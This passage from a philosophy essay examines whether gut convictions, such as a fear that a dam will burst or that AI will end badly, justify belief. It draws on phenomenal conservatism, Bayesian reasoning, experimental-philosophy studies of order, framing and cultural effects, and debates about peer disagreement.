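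Defenders can try to avoid these results by using a rule devised by Richard Jeffrey, which lets an experience change your credence in a claim directly, without your having to conditionalise on having had the experience. When the sticks seem to match, your credence that they match might jump to 60%. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio call this the "oomph" view, because having a seeming does more for you than knowing that you will have it. They regard it as the most promising way to combine phenomenal conservatism with probability, but they don't accept it. If someone you trust tells you, while your eyes are shut, that the painting in front of you will seem to be the most beautiful in the world, you should still think it very unlikely that it is. When you open your eyes and it seems as you were told, it is hard to see why you should now think it more likely than not. The view also lets people foresee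 that their confidence will go up whatever they see, which most Bayesians consider irrational.

Leaving probability out doesn't help much either. The sticks seem to match because they are close in length and eyesight has limits, and that is still an excellent explanation if we talk only about reasons for belief.

These cases count much less against Huemer's weaker claim that a seeming supplies *some* justification. When the sticks seemed to match, the probability that they did rose from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 54, so the seeming was a reason to think that they matched. The claim has odd exceptions. For example, if it seemed to someone that there are no seemings, that would prove there are some. If the claim is only generally true, Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio doubt that seemings are special, because the fact that an intelligent being believes something is also, in general, weak evidence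 for it. Ruth should then count Paul's feeling as well as her own. If hers has a likelihood ratio of three, his has a ratio of a third, and they arose independently, the two cancel out and her probability is unchanged.

To use such a ratio, a person needs a starting credence. The woman below the dam can find out how often such dams fail. If one in 10,000 fails each year, a feeling with a ratio of three raises her credence to about three in 10,000, which is probably less likely than a failure feels to her. Ruth has no such records. If she knew her feeling's ratio, she might know how far to move her credence, but she would still have to get her starting point from arguments about AI.

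### Noticing that one has a feeling

Moretti's reply to White relies on the difference between having an experience and believing that one has it. He argues that the belief replaces the experience as evidence as soon as a person reflects, if she can work out what it supports.

Suppose you are in a square room with your eyes shut, facing one of its walls at random. You know that two walls are white and two are red, and that a hidden red lamp makes one of the white walls look red. You open your eyes, and the wall in front of you looks red. According to Moretti, this experience at first gives you prima facie justification for believing that the wall is red, and therefore that it isn't the white wall with the lamp. Then you think, "This wall looks red to me." Three of the walls would look red, and two of those are red, so the probability that this wall is red is 2/3. Moretti says that you should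 now go by this figure, which is too low for outright belief. The probability that you aren't facing the white wall with the lamp has fallen from 3/4 to 2/3, as White would predict. Moretti adds that if an infallible oracle had told you beforehand that the wall would look red, your probability should already have been 2/3, and opening your eyes should have made no difference.

In later work Moretti calls this the problem of reflective awareness. Because of it, he thinks, the woman could lose her justification just by wondering where her fear of the dam came from. Once she attends to the seeming instead of the dam, she has a fact about herself to explain, namely that it seems to her the dam will burst. That fact supports a burst only to the extent that it is more probable if the dam is going to burst than if it isn't. Moretti infers that phenomenal conservatism can't answer the sceptic effectively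 or serve as the general basis for foundationalism, the view that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs.

An unreflective person then seems better off than a thoughtful one, since she keeps a justification that the thoughtful person loses. Moretti accepts that small children, who can't examine their own experiences, have this kind of justification, and he counts their case as one reason to believe that it exists. But he says that an adult who refused to reflect would be epistemically irresponsible, so the woman can't protect her conviction by refusing to examine it.

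She might instead say that she learns nothing from reflection, because she has no idea how often people have such feelings about dams that turn out to be sound. Moretti's reply to White leaves some room for this, since he holds that an experience keeps its direct force if the person can't work out what her belief about it supports. But he has in mind someone who knows nothing about the alternative, as we might know nothing about a deceiving demon. Most of us know quite a lot about anxiety, so the woman has some information even if she can't give an exact figure.

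Kevin McCain and Moretti press the same objection in *Reflective awareness, phenomenal conservatism, and phenomenal explanationism*. They favour phenomenal explanationism, which says, roughly, that a seeming supports a belief when the truth of the belief best explains why things seem that way. On this view the woman has to ask whether a weak dam explains her feeling better than her nerves do, which is close to asking whether the feeling and a future burst have a common cause. McAllister (2024), in *Seeming and reflective awareness*, denies that explanationism has this advantage and holds that Huemer's principle answers scepticism better. He disagrees with them mostly about scepticism. He might not disagree much about an adult with a bare conviction that a technology will end badly, because he thinks a seeming that comes from no established faculty already has a defeater.

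Anyone who asks whether her gut conviction is a reason to believe something is already aware of having it, and has probably begun to wonder where it came from. If Moretti is right, she has by then lost any direct justification the conviction gave her. Even if he is wrong, Huemer's principle doesn't determine how strong that justification is. To put a figure on her confidence, she has to estimate how much more likely she would be to have the conviction if it were true than if it were false.

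### "About one in ten"

So far the feelings have presented a danger as real or likely, but a feeling can also include a probability. Suppose it seems to a man further down the valley that the dam has about a one in ten chance of bursting in the next decade. The probability is part of what seems true to him. A firm seeming that the chance is one in ten is different from a faint seeming that the dam will burst. If he trusts the firm seeming, he should also believe that the dam will probably hold.

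On Huemer's principle, if nothing defeats the seeming, the man has some reason to believe that the chance of a burst is about one in ten. If he trusted the seeming completely, his credence would be 10%. More sensibly, he might think there is a 30% probability that it reflects something about the dam, in which case 10% would be right. In the remaining 70%, it reflects nothing, and he would give the same 2% as he would have without it. His credence should then be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%.

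He also shouldn't treat the number as a likelihood ratio or apply a ratio to it without asking what it already includes. If "about one in ten" is his overall impression after considering the dam's age and how rarely dams fail, it already includes his prior probability. Multiplying it by a factor for the strength of his feeling would count the same considerations twice.

The number is also unlikely to be very precise. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio describe a person looking at one of five very similar shades of red. Even if the third shade is the most likely, the probability that she is seeing exactly that shade may be well below half. People are probably no better at telling a feeling of one in ten from a feeling of one in eight or one in twelve. At most, the man's seeming could justify him in thinking that the chance lies somewhere in that region, which may be wide.

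Someone who feels that an event has a one in ten chance would have much better reason to rely on that number if about one in ten of the things that had felt that likely to him had happened. He could check this for rain or late trains by keeping a list for a year. He couldn't check a feeling that human extinction has a one in ten chance this way. He would have to assume that a feeling that is reliable for trains is also reliable for extinction, which the list can't establish.

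## Experiments on order and wording: Truetemp, the trolley and the disease problem

Nobody can check a feeling about human extinction against a record of past cases, but people can sometimes detect mistakes without one. If a kitchen scale shows 400 grams for a bag of flour in the morning and 500 grams for the same bag in the evening, at least one reading is wrong, even if nobody knows what the bag weighs. Psychologists and philosophers have tested human judgment in a similar way. They look for order effects, in which a person's judgment about a case changes because of the case she considered before it, and framing effects, in which it changes because of wording that doesn't alter the substance of the question. Philosophers who use surveys and experiments in this way call their work experimental philosophy.

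### The thermometer in the head

Keith Lehrer published the Truetemp case in 1990. A surgeon implants a tiny device in a man's head. The device measures the temperature and makes him think of it. These thoughts are very reliable, but the man doesn't know why he has them and never checks a thermometer. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer held that the man doesn't *know* this. If Lehrer is right, the case refutes reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is true belief produced by a sufficiently reliable process. The case resembles BonJour's story of Norman the clairvoyant.

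Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg (2008) gave 228 undergraduates a simpler version, in which a falling rock rewires the brain of a man called Charles so that he is always right about the temperature. The students rated the claim that Charles knows it is 71 degrees in his room, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. Some had just read about a chemistry professor who learns from a leading journal that two floor cleaners make a poisonous gas when mixed, a clear case of knowledge. Others had just read about Dave, who gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, is right about half the time, and happens to be right this time. The average rating was 2.8 when students read about Charles first, 2.4 after the professor and 3.2 after Dave. Students apparently judged Charles by comparison with the person they had just read about. Swain and her colleagues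 concluded that philosophers should not use intuitions about Truetemp as evidence against reliabilism.

Jennifer Wright (2010) found a similar pattern with yes-or-no answers. In her first experiment, 40% of students said that Charles knew the temperature after a clear case of knowledge, and 55% said so after the case of Dave and his coin. In her second, which used a version closer to Lehrer's, the figures were 57% and 84%. People also reported more confidence about clear cases like the professor's, and their answers to those cases hardly changed with the order. Wright concluded that people have some awareness of which of their intuitions are stable, which would help anyone deciding whether to trust a gut conviction.

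Later experiments have mostly failed to reproduce the order effect on Truetemp. In *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019), Adrian Ziółkowski described failed attempts to repeat the 2008 result. A team then ran three much larger experiments online. In the first, 1,626 people used the five-point scale, and the averages were 3.47 after the professor, 3.53 after Dave and 3.61 with nothing before. In the second, 740 people answered yes or no. Of those who read only about Charles, 39% said that he knew, compared with 41% after the professor and 57% after Dave. The difference Dave made was about as large as in Wright's first experiment. But in the third, where 555 people read a version almost identical to Lehrer's, the figures were 61% with nothing before, 65% after a clear case of knowledge and 68% after Dave, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

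Order probably has little effect on people's answers about Truetemp, and any effect may depend on the exact wording and on requiring a yes or no answer. This also weakens Wright's conclusion about confidence, which she based on finding that people felt less sure about the cases where order changed their answers. Truetemp was one of her main examples, and order may not change answers to it much.

### Two hundred saved or four hundred dead

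The evidence is much stronger for the disease problem, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman gave to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). In the problem, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts, and there are two programmes to choose from. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a 1/3 probability that nobody would die and a 2/3 probability that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first.

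The two descriptions describe the same pair of programmes, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by how people value gains and losses. Each further life saved adds a little less to how good an outcome feels, so 200 certain survivors feel better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Each further death likewise adds a little less to how bad an outcome feels, so 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths. The wording determines whether people think of survivors or deaths. Tversky and Kahneman observed the same reversal among university teachers and doctors.

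David Mandel has argued that the students may have been more reasonable than they look. In ordinary speech, "200 people will be saved" can mean that *at least* 200 will be, and "400 people will die" that at least 400 will. On that reading the two descriptions differ, and it makes sense to choose the certain programme in the first and the gamble in the second. This may account for some of the effect. But on this account, the wording should matter just as much in a second problem of this kind. In a later experiment on philosophers and other academics, it mattered less the second time, because people's second answers stayed closer to their first.

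The problem gave the students the probabilities, so they only had to decide which risk was more acceptable. The experiment therefore suggests that feelings about which risks to take are sensitive to wording, but it provides little evidence about feelings that something is likely to happen. Such feelings can be unstable in other ways, for instance when people state the chance of an AI catastrophe in a different format.

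### What a shift of twenty points proves

Suppose researchers divide people at random into two groups, and 60% of the first group accept a claim in one wording while 40% of the second accept it in another. Both percentages include people who would accept the claim in either wording, so the difference between them comes from people who would accept it in only one. Those who would accept it only in the first wording outnumber those who would accept it only in the second by 20 percentage points. So at least 20% of people would accept the claim in one wording but not the other.

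If the right answer is the same for both wordings, each of these people gets one of them wrong. When both wordings are equally common, they are wrong half the time, so at least 10% of all the answers are wrong.

The true figure could be much higher. We would see the same 60% and 40% if six people in ten accepted the claim only in the first wording and the other four only in the second, so that everyone's answer depended on the wording. That is unlikely, but an experiment in which each person sees one wording can't rule it out. The 10% also leaves out ordinary disagreement. If the claim is either true for everyone or false for everyone, half of all the answers in this example are wrong, because on average half the people accept it. The change of wording by itself shows that at least 10% of the answers are wrong, and this holds even if the right answer differs from person to person, as it may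 when people with different attitudes to risk choose between programmes.

In the disease problem, the share of students choosing the certain programme fell from 72% to 22% when the outcomes were described as deaths instead of lives saved. At least half of the students must therefore have been ready to choose differently under the other wording. If each person ought to make the same choice under either description, at least a quarter of the choices were mistaken.

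An error rate also limits how far an intuition can move a credence. If an intuition about a yes-or-no question is wrong 10% of the time, whichever answer is right, its likelihood ratio is 90 to 10, or nine. With an error rate of 25%, the ratio falls to three. The error rate calculated from wording effects is only a minimum, so the ratio calculated from it is a maximum.

### Whether philosophers do better

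Philosophers have often replied that the early experiments tested the wrong people. Students' intuitions may change with the order of the stories only because students are beginners. Maćkiewicz, Kuś and Hensel (2023), in *The influence of philosophical training on the evaluation of philosophical cases*, describe this "expertise defence" as the view that years of training have probably made professional philosophers' intuitions better than other people's. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that for the defence to work, philosophers' intuitions must be not just different but less open to influences that have nothing to do with the truth.

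The best tests of this use the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and you can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the Push case, you can save the five only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. Most people judge pushing to be worse. Some philosophers explain the difference by the doctrine of double effect, according to which killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them.

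In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave pairs of such cases, in varying order, to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. All the groups showed order effects of similar size. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. Of those who saw Switch before Push, 62% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. This is worrying because philosophers are supposed to use such principles to correct unreliable reactions to cases.

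Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) designed the second experiment in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* to give expertise the best possible chance of making a difference. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They also added a Drop case, in which you pull a lever to drop a person into the path of the boxcar.

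Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Diverting the boxcar (Switch) scored 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after Push or Drop, moving from somewhat good to slightly bad. The score for pushing the hiker (Push) barely changed, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. As a result, 24% of participants rated Switch and Push as equally good or bad when Switch came first, and 45% did so when Push came first.

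Order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. People told to reflect took roughly twice as long to answer, but order affected them just as much. Philosophers who said they were experts on these very cases, or that they had already settled their opinions about them, did no better. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share rating the trolley cases alike was 26% in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% among the other philosophers. The specialists' worse result may be due to chance, as may a slight sign elsewhere in the results that philosophers as a whole resisted order better than other academics. The experiment had too few specialists to detect a small advantage.

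Schwitzgebel and Cushman also gave all participants versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when their first such problem described deaths, compared with 32% when it described lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. By the calculation above, the wording determined the choices of at least 47% of the philosophers, although 62% of philosophers in the study said they were familiar with framing effects or loss aversion. This result is hard to reconcile with the expertise defence.

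The later experiment did not replicate the 2012 finding that the order of cases affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect. This time, 59% endorsed it when Switch came first and 62% when it came second. Philosophers' principles may therefore be steadier than their verdicts on cases, though Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that whether philosophers saw Push or Drop affected their view of harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way.

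Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested whether five known biases affect laypeople and expert moral philosophers. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) describes one of their scenarios, in which a man on a pier sees a shark swimming towards five swimmers, and the question is worded in terms of either people saved or people killed. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but in some cases the ethicists had a slight advantage over the laypeople. These results are a little more favourable to experts than those on the trolley, but defenders of expertise expected more than a slight advantage.

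Experience with real risks doesn't seem to protect people from the effects of wording either. Valerie Reyna and colleagues (2014) found that intelligence analysts were more likely than college students to change their answer to the disease problem when its wording changed.

It may be unfair to expect training to help in these cases. The nurse who senses that an infant has sepsis finds out within days whether she was right and can learn from her mistakes, but a philosopher can study boxcar cases for decades without finding out whether any of her verdicts was correct. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback may reduce bias more effectively than general instruction in reasoning. If so, an expert on a danger that has never occurred, who also lacks feedback, is in much the same position as the philosopher.

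### From instability to distrust

Weinberg, Alexander and Edouard Machery have used experiments like these to argue that philosophers should rely much less on intuitions about cases. Their arguments differ in detail, but they share roughly this structure:

1. People's intuitions about some cases change with the order or wording of the cases.
2. The order and wording have nothing to do with whether the intuitions are true.
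3. If such things often change our intuitions, and we can't tell when they have, we should not treat the intuitions as good evidence.
4. They do often change our intuitions, and we usually can't tell.

Weinberg's main objection to relying on intuitions is that we cannot find their mistakes. Eyesight is often wrong too, but we know a lot about when it is, such as at a distance or in poor light, and we can check by walking up to an object and touching it. He calls a source of evidence hopeless if we have no such means of catching its errors. Machery, in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), emphasises how unreliable our judgments are about the strange situations philosophers describe, and recommends that we suspend judgment about those situations.

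Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that framing effects leave moral intuitions unjustified unless we have independent confirmation of them. Joanna Demaree-Cotton (2016) reanalysed the experiments he relied on and found that, on average, around four in five judgments would have been the same under either framing. She argues that someone who knows this still has good reason to trust a moral intuition without independent confirmation.

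Larger reviews also suggest that the typical effect is modest. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021), Kelsey McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, pooled 146 experiments. On average, moral judgments differed by half a standard deviation between positive and negative wordings. If judgments follow a bell curve, that is about the difference between 40% and 60% of people accepting a claim. After the team corrected for journals' tendency to publish experiments that find an effect, the difference shrank to 0.22 of a standard deviation, or roughly 46% against 54%. From a difference that small, we could conclude only that at least about 4% of the judgments were wrong.

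Demaree-Cotton's point is good, but her figure is the most favourable that the experiments allow. It counts only the net movement between two groups, so it misses shifts in opposite directions that cancel out. It also covers only one change at a time. A judgment unaffected by a change of wording might still shift with the order of the cases or a person's mood, and Machery argues that small effects can add up. Alexander and Weinberg add that a philosopher may reject a whole theory because of a single counterexample, so even infrequent errors matter. If a theory is tested against seven cases, each with an independent 10% chance of being misjudged, the chance of at least one misjudgment is about 52%.

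Joshua Knobe thinks the whole debate started from a mistaken impression. Knobe (2021) recounts that early experiments in which a change of situation seemed to change people's intuitions attracted enormous attention. He expected to find more examples when he began to look. But in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, Knobe (2020) reports that people's intuitions mostly stayed the same when researchers changed the situation in ways one might have expected to matter. Whether intuitions stay the same across cultures is a separate question. The replications of Truetemp fit his view, but the order effects that several teams have found in trolley cases do not.

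Knobe writes on The Experimental Philosophy Blog that when he looks at both versions of the disease problem, it seems to him that the safe programme is right in the first, that the risky programme is right in the second, and that the right answer can't differ between them. All three intuitions are stable, and he has them at the same time. He compares framing effects to visual illusions, which persist even when we know about them. On his interpretation, the experiment shows that the intuitions are inconsistent, not that they are unstable. They still can't all be relied on, because at least one of the three must be false.

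### What is left of Huemer's principle

These experiments give no counterexample to phenomenal conservatism. Huemer never claimed that seemings are mostly stable, and his principle allows for defeaters. A person who learns that she would probably have reacted differently to a case if she had read another story first acquires an undercutting defeater, as the visitor to the widget factory did when he heard about the red lamps. The experiments may therefore show that many of our intuitions have defeaters.

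Huemer's principle has an odd consequence for people who haven't heard of the experiments. Suppose one philosopher has just read the Push case and thinks it is slightly wrong to divert the boxcar, while another reads Switch first and thinks it is slightly good. Both have some justification on this principle, even though they disagree only because they read the cases in a different order. Huemer can accept this, just as he accepts that the hallucinating man is reasonable to believe his cat is there. McGrath and Siegel's complaint about the gold prospector does not obviously apply, because no wish or unfounded fear has affected how the case seems to either philosopher. A defender of reliability would say that neither has much justification for a verdict that changes so easily with the order of the cases.

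How much justification a person loses on learning of these experiments depends on the intuition. The verdict on pushing the hiker moved so little that someone who finds it wrong to push him has hardly any new reason for doubt. Her sense that diverting the boxcar is somewhat good now gives her much less justification. A defeater can also be partial. A person who learns that one answer in ten is wrong because of the wording should be less sure of her own, but she needn't discard it. If she knows which way the wording shifts people's answers, she can judge her own more accurately. Someone who reads about deaths and still chooses the safe programme has gone against the wording, so her choice is less likely to be an effect of it.

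In the disease problem, a person can find a defeater without reading any experiments. If she considers both descriptions, her intuitions about what to choose conflict, but she can also see that the descriptions are equivalent, so each intuition counts against the other. She can't settle the conflict with a ruler, as she could with the Müller-Lyer lines. She has to fall back on a general principle about how to weigh lives against probabilities, or admit that she has no settled view.

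The check is useful for gut convictions because people can do part of it themselves. The woman who lives below the dam can ask herself how she feels about a 1% chance that it will burst this year, and then about a 99% chance that it will hold. If the first alarms her and the second doesn't, her alarm is partly a response to the wording. She can't test the effect of order this way, because she can't read the engineer's report for the first time again. She also can't rely on how firm her opinion feels if she is like the philosophers who thought their views on the trolley were stable but whose answers still depended on the order of the cases.

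Passing the check is modest evidence for a conviction, because an unreliable one might have failed. But a consistently wrong one can pass too, just as a kitchen scale that adds 100 grams to everything gives the same reading morning and evening. If the woman has an anxious temperament, she may feel sure that the dam will burst however anyone describes it to her, and whatever she has read beforehand.

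## Experiments across cultures: the Gettier case and its replications

A person who always gives the same answer can still learn something from other people's answers. If one kitchen scale always shows 400 grams for a bag of flour and another always shows 500, at least one is wrong, though you can't tell which from the readings alone. Since 2001, experimental philosophers have looked for such conflicts between the answers of different groups of people, mostly using stories about knowledge.

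### The Buick and the Pontiac

In 1963, Edmund Gettier described people who have a justified true belief but, most philosophers think, don't have knowledge. The driver who mistakes poodles for sheep, and is right only by luck that there is a sheep in the pasture, is one example. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, used a simpler story. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so he thinks that she drives an American car. He doesn't know that the Buick was recently stolen, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but the reason concerns a car that Jill no longer has. The researchers asked whether Bob really knows that Jill's car is American or merely believes it.

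The participants were undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey. Of 66 Western students, 49 (74%) gave the usual answer among philosophers, that Bob only believes it. Only 10 of 23 East Asian students (43%) and 9 of 23 students whose families came from the Indian subcontinent (39%) agreed.

Weinberg and colleagues had expected East Asian students to answer differently from Western students. The psychologist Richard Nisbett and his collaborators had found that East Asians tend to classify things by overall similarity, while Westerners pay more attention to causes. Bob's situation is very similar to ordinary knowledge, but the evidence that caused his belief is out of date. The researchers had no such prediction for students from the Indian subcontinent, and analysed their answers only after finding the difference between the other two groups.

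They also stopped adults in the centre of a nearby town and offered them McDonald's vouchers to answer questions. In one story, a father at the zoo correctly says that an animal is a zebra, but from where he is standing he couldn't tell it from a cleverly disguised mule. Eight of the 24 people who had never attended college said that he knew it was a zebra, compared with 4 of the 34 who had.

All the groups agreed about Dave, who had a "special feeling" that a coin would land heads. Of 61 Western students, 59 said that he only believed it would, and so did all eight East Asian students who read the story. None of these groups tended to treat a strong feeling as knowledge when it had a poor record.

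Weinberg and colleagues end by asking whom philosophers mean by "we" when they appeal to "our" intuitions. If intuitions about Bob do depend on culture, philosophers who test theories of knowledge against their own intuitions need to explain why those should count for more than other people's.

But the East Asian group had only 23 students. If two of the 13 who said that Bob knows had changed their answers, a majority would have agreed with the philosophers. Even if the students were a random sample of a larger population, 13 out of 23 would be compatible with a true figure from about 37% to 74%. If the groups did not differ, a gap as large as the one between Western and East Asian students would come up by chance less than 1% of the time. However, the researchers compared several groups on several stories, which made it more likely that such a gap would appear by chance in at least one comparison.

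### Whom "Gödel" refers to

A second claimed difference concerns names. One theory holds that a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it. Most philosophers think Saul Kripke refuted this theory with stories like this one. The only thing a man has heard about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved a famous theorem. In the story, someone called Schmidt proved it, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. The description fits Schmidt, but it seems to most philosophers that the man is talking about Gödel when he says "Gödel".

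In 2004, Machery, Ron Mallon, Nichols and Stich gave stories modelled on Kripke's to undergraduates in Hong Kong and the United States. The American students tended to share Kripke's intuition, while the Hong Kong students more often gave the answer that fits the older theory. In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon, Machery and colleagues add that these intuitions also vary within a single culture. They argue that philosophers should stop drawing substantial conclusions from theories about what words refer to.

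Critics have replied that the question in the experiment was ambiguous. Participants could take it to be about whom the speaker has in mind or whom the name refers to, and these can differ. Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood found that this ambiguity affected the Western answers. The groups may therefore have differed partly because they understood the question differently.

### Repeating the experiments

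The original result about Bob has not held up well. Hamid Seyedsayamdost collected answers from four sources, two online and two in person, and did not find the group differences that Weinberg and colleagues had reported. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan repeated the Buick story, and FORRT's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in a database of replications, records their result as a failure to replicate. Stich, one of the original study's three researchers, joined Machery and others in comparing people in the United States, Japan, Brazil and India. In all four countries most people denied that the person in a Gettier case has knowledge, at least when the researchers asked in certain ways.

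Machery, Stich and colleagues then extended the comparison to 24 sites and 17 languages in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, with 2,230 people in the final sample. In their story, a man whose wife is late home rings a hospital and learns that it has admitted a patient with her name. He rushes out to drive there, but the patient is a different woman. His wife has had a heart attack and is in another hospital. He is right that she is in hospital, but only by luck.

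The researchers first asked whether the man knew that his wife was in hospital. Clear majorities at five sites, including those in France and Italy, said that he knew, and clear majorities at six others said that he didn't. People sometimes use "know" to mean "feel sure", so the researchers also asked participants to choose whether the man knew, or "thought he knew" but did not actually know. At 23 of the 24 sites, roughly 70% to 90% of people said that he didn't actually know. The exception was a sample of 21 Bedouins in Israel, which is too small to support a conclusion.

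Offering people the phrase "thought he knew" may encourage them to choose it. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman had made this sort of objection to the earlier study by Jennifer Nagel and her colleagues from which the questions were adapted. Still, a leading question can't easily explain why people in China, Brazil and Britain answered the plain question in much the same way.

Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, ran a still larger test, with 4,724 people in 19 regions. Each participant read three stories. In one, Darrel correctly identifies an animal, although it is the only one of its species among many of another species that looks almost identical. Of the people who read this version, 60% said that Darrel knew what the animal was, compared with 71% of those who read a version without the look-alikes. In another story, about a woman called Emma, the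 figures were 18% and 35%. Across all three stories, participants denied knowledge in 57% of their answers to the Gettier versions, and in 43% even of their answers to the plain versions, where nothing had gone wrong. The researchers found no variation between the places where they collected data, though answers varied widely between stories.

Over the same period, a project led by Florian Cova repeated 40 experiments from across experimental philosophy and got the original result about 70% of the time. Reported demographic differences may be less reliable. One contributor to the discussion at Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?* writes that a great many of them have failed to replicate.

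Knobe, who argued that intuitions mostly stay the same when the situation changes, has reviewed the evidence on demographic groups and reached a similar conclusion. In Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, Machery and Stich argue that he relied on a selective sample of studies and that the wider literature shows significant variation. One possibility they raise is that Americans and East Asians have robustly different intuitions about reference.

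The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a difference. Knobe replies that even in the studies Machery and Stich cite, the same patterns usually appear in every group. The hospital story shows how both sides can be right. On the question with two descriptions, people at 11 sites were significantly more likely than people in France to deny that the man had knowledge, after the researchers allowed for age, personality and other factors. That is real variation, but most people in France also denied that he had knowledge.

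There is now little reason to think that culture reverses people's intuitions about simple Gettier cases, and the 2001 result was probably a fluke of small samples. The evidence that intuitions about reference differ across cultures is stronger, but its interpretation is still disputed. Smaller differences in how many people share an intuition seem to be common.

### Somebody is wrong

In the replications, most of the gap between cultures disappeared, but people still disagreed. Even where 80% of people say the man doesn't know his wife is in hospital, 20% say he does. If the right answer doesn't depend on who is judging, at least a fifth of those people are wrong.

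Disagreement between people raises a different problem from order and framing effects. In the disease problem, the same person can find both answers intuitive and see for herself that they conflict. When two people disagree, each may have a single, steady intuition. Each knows of the other's only from being told, and the disagreement itself doesn't show which of them is mistaken.

People can give different answers about a case without anyone being mistaken. If some people use "know" to mean "feel sure", they can say that the man in the Gettier case knew without contradicting those who say he didn't. People can talk past each other about danger in the same way. But suppose the woman below the dam and her neighbour agree that the question is whether the dam will burst within ten years. It seems clear to her that it will and clear to him that it won't, so one of these seemings is false.

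Some philosophers think that she should move towards his view. David Christensen imagines two friends who separately work out each person's share of a dinner bill in their heads. They are equally good at arithmetic, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks that both should become much less confident in their answers. Adam Elga's reason is that if you thought beforehand that you and your friend were equally likely to be right in a disagreement, then discovering that you disagree gives you no reason to favour yourself.

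If her feeling about the dam and her neighbour's cancel out, as Ruth's and Paul's might, moving towards the neighbour's view should return her credence to where it was before she considered either feeling, which need not be 50%. For an ordinary dam, it might be close to the rate at which such dams fail.

This advice is a problem for a phenomenal conservative, because it will still seem to the woman that the dam is about to burst. Huemer can say that the neighbour's opinion is a defeater, and that she should treat her seeming as she treats the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion. But on Smithies's reading of Huemer, the stronger of two conflicting seemings prevails. Her own impression of the dam is vivid, while she has only a memory of what the neighbour said and a sense that he is a sensible man. If they both went by strength alone, each would nearly always keep their own view. To avoid this,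 she has to give weight to a more general seeming, that two equally good judges are equally likely to be right. That claim is hard to deny, but she must let it override a much livelier feeling.

Other philosophers think that a person may sometimes keep her view when others disagree. Thomas Kelly argues that it matters who responded correctly to the evidence. If one friend added up the bill properly and the other made a mistake, the first has a better reason for her answer, even though the other feels just as confident. This is plausible for arithmetic, where someone can get the calculation right. It helps a person with a gut conviction less, because she can't point to the steps that led her to it.

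Peter van Inwagen considered another justification for standing firm in discussing his disagreement with David Lewis about free will. He regarded Lewis as a brilliant philosopher who knew all the same arguments, and he was inclined to think that he himself must have some insight he couldn't communicate to Lewis. Ruth might say the same of herself and Paul. But Paul can say it too, and an insight that nobody else can examine gives neither of them a reason to think that Ruth had it.

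A phenomenal conservative will more naturally stand firm than give way. On Huemer's principle, the woman's belief is justified by how things seem to *her*, and her neighbour's confidence doesn't make the dam seem sound to her. But if she stands firm for this reason, she has to allow that he may do the same. And if Moretti is right about reflection, she can't keep favouring her own feeling over his, because once she treats the fact that she has it as evidence, that evidence is a fact about one person's mind, just as his feeling is.

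### Looking for a reason to prefer one side

The woman would be in a better position if she had evidence, independent of the disagreement, about which of them was more likely to be mistaken. Machery and colleagues, for example, gave their participants a short test of whether people check the answer that first comes to mind. The odds of denying that the man knew his wife was in hospital were two to three times as high for participants with full marks as for those who got nothing right.

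The researchers suggest that people who say the husband knew are making a mistake like the one readers make with the sentence "The old man the boat", which looks ungrammatical until they notice that "man" is the verb. His situation looks like ordinary knowledge until one thinks about why he is right. If this explanation is correct, those who say he didn't know can keep their view, because they have a reason to think the others are mistaken.

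The same experiment also found that more conscientious people were less likely to deny that the man knew. If 80% of the least conscientious people denied it, an effect of this size would mean that about 60% of the most conscientious did. Machery and colleagues see no reason to prefer the judgments of either more or less conscientious people, and they conclude that in such cases we ought to suspend judgment.

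In the dam case, one reason to prefer a side might be that the neighbour has worked on dams, or that the woman's past worries about buildings have usually proved correct. Ruth and Paul can't appeal to what they have read, since they have read the same essays. Each could look for mistakes in the other's thinking, but would have to check their own just as carefully. Paul's disagreement with Ruth isn't enough to show that he has made a mistake.

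### When everyone agrees

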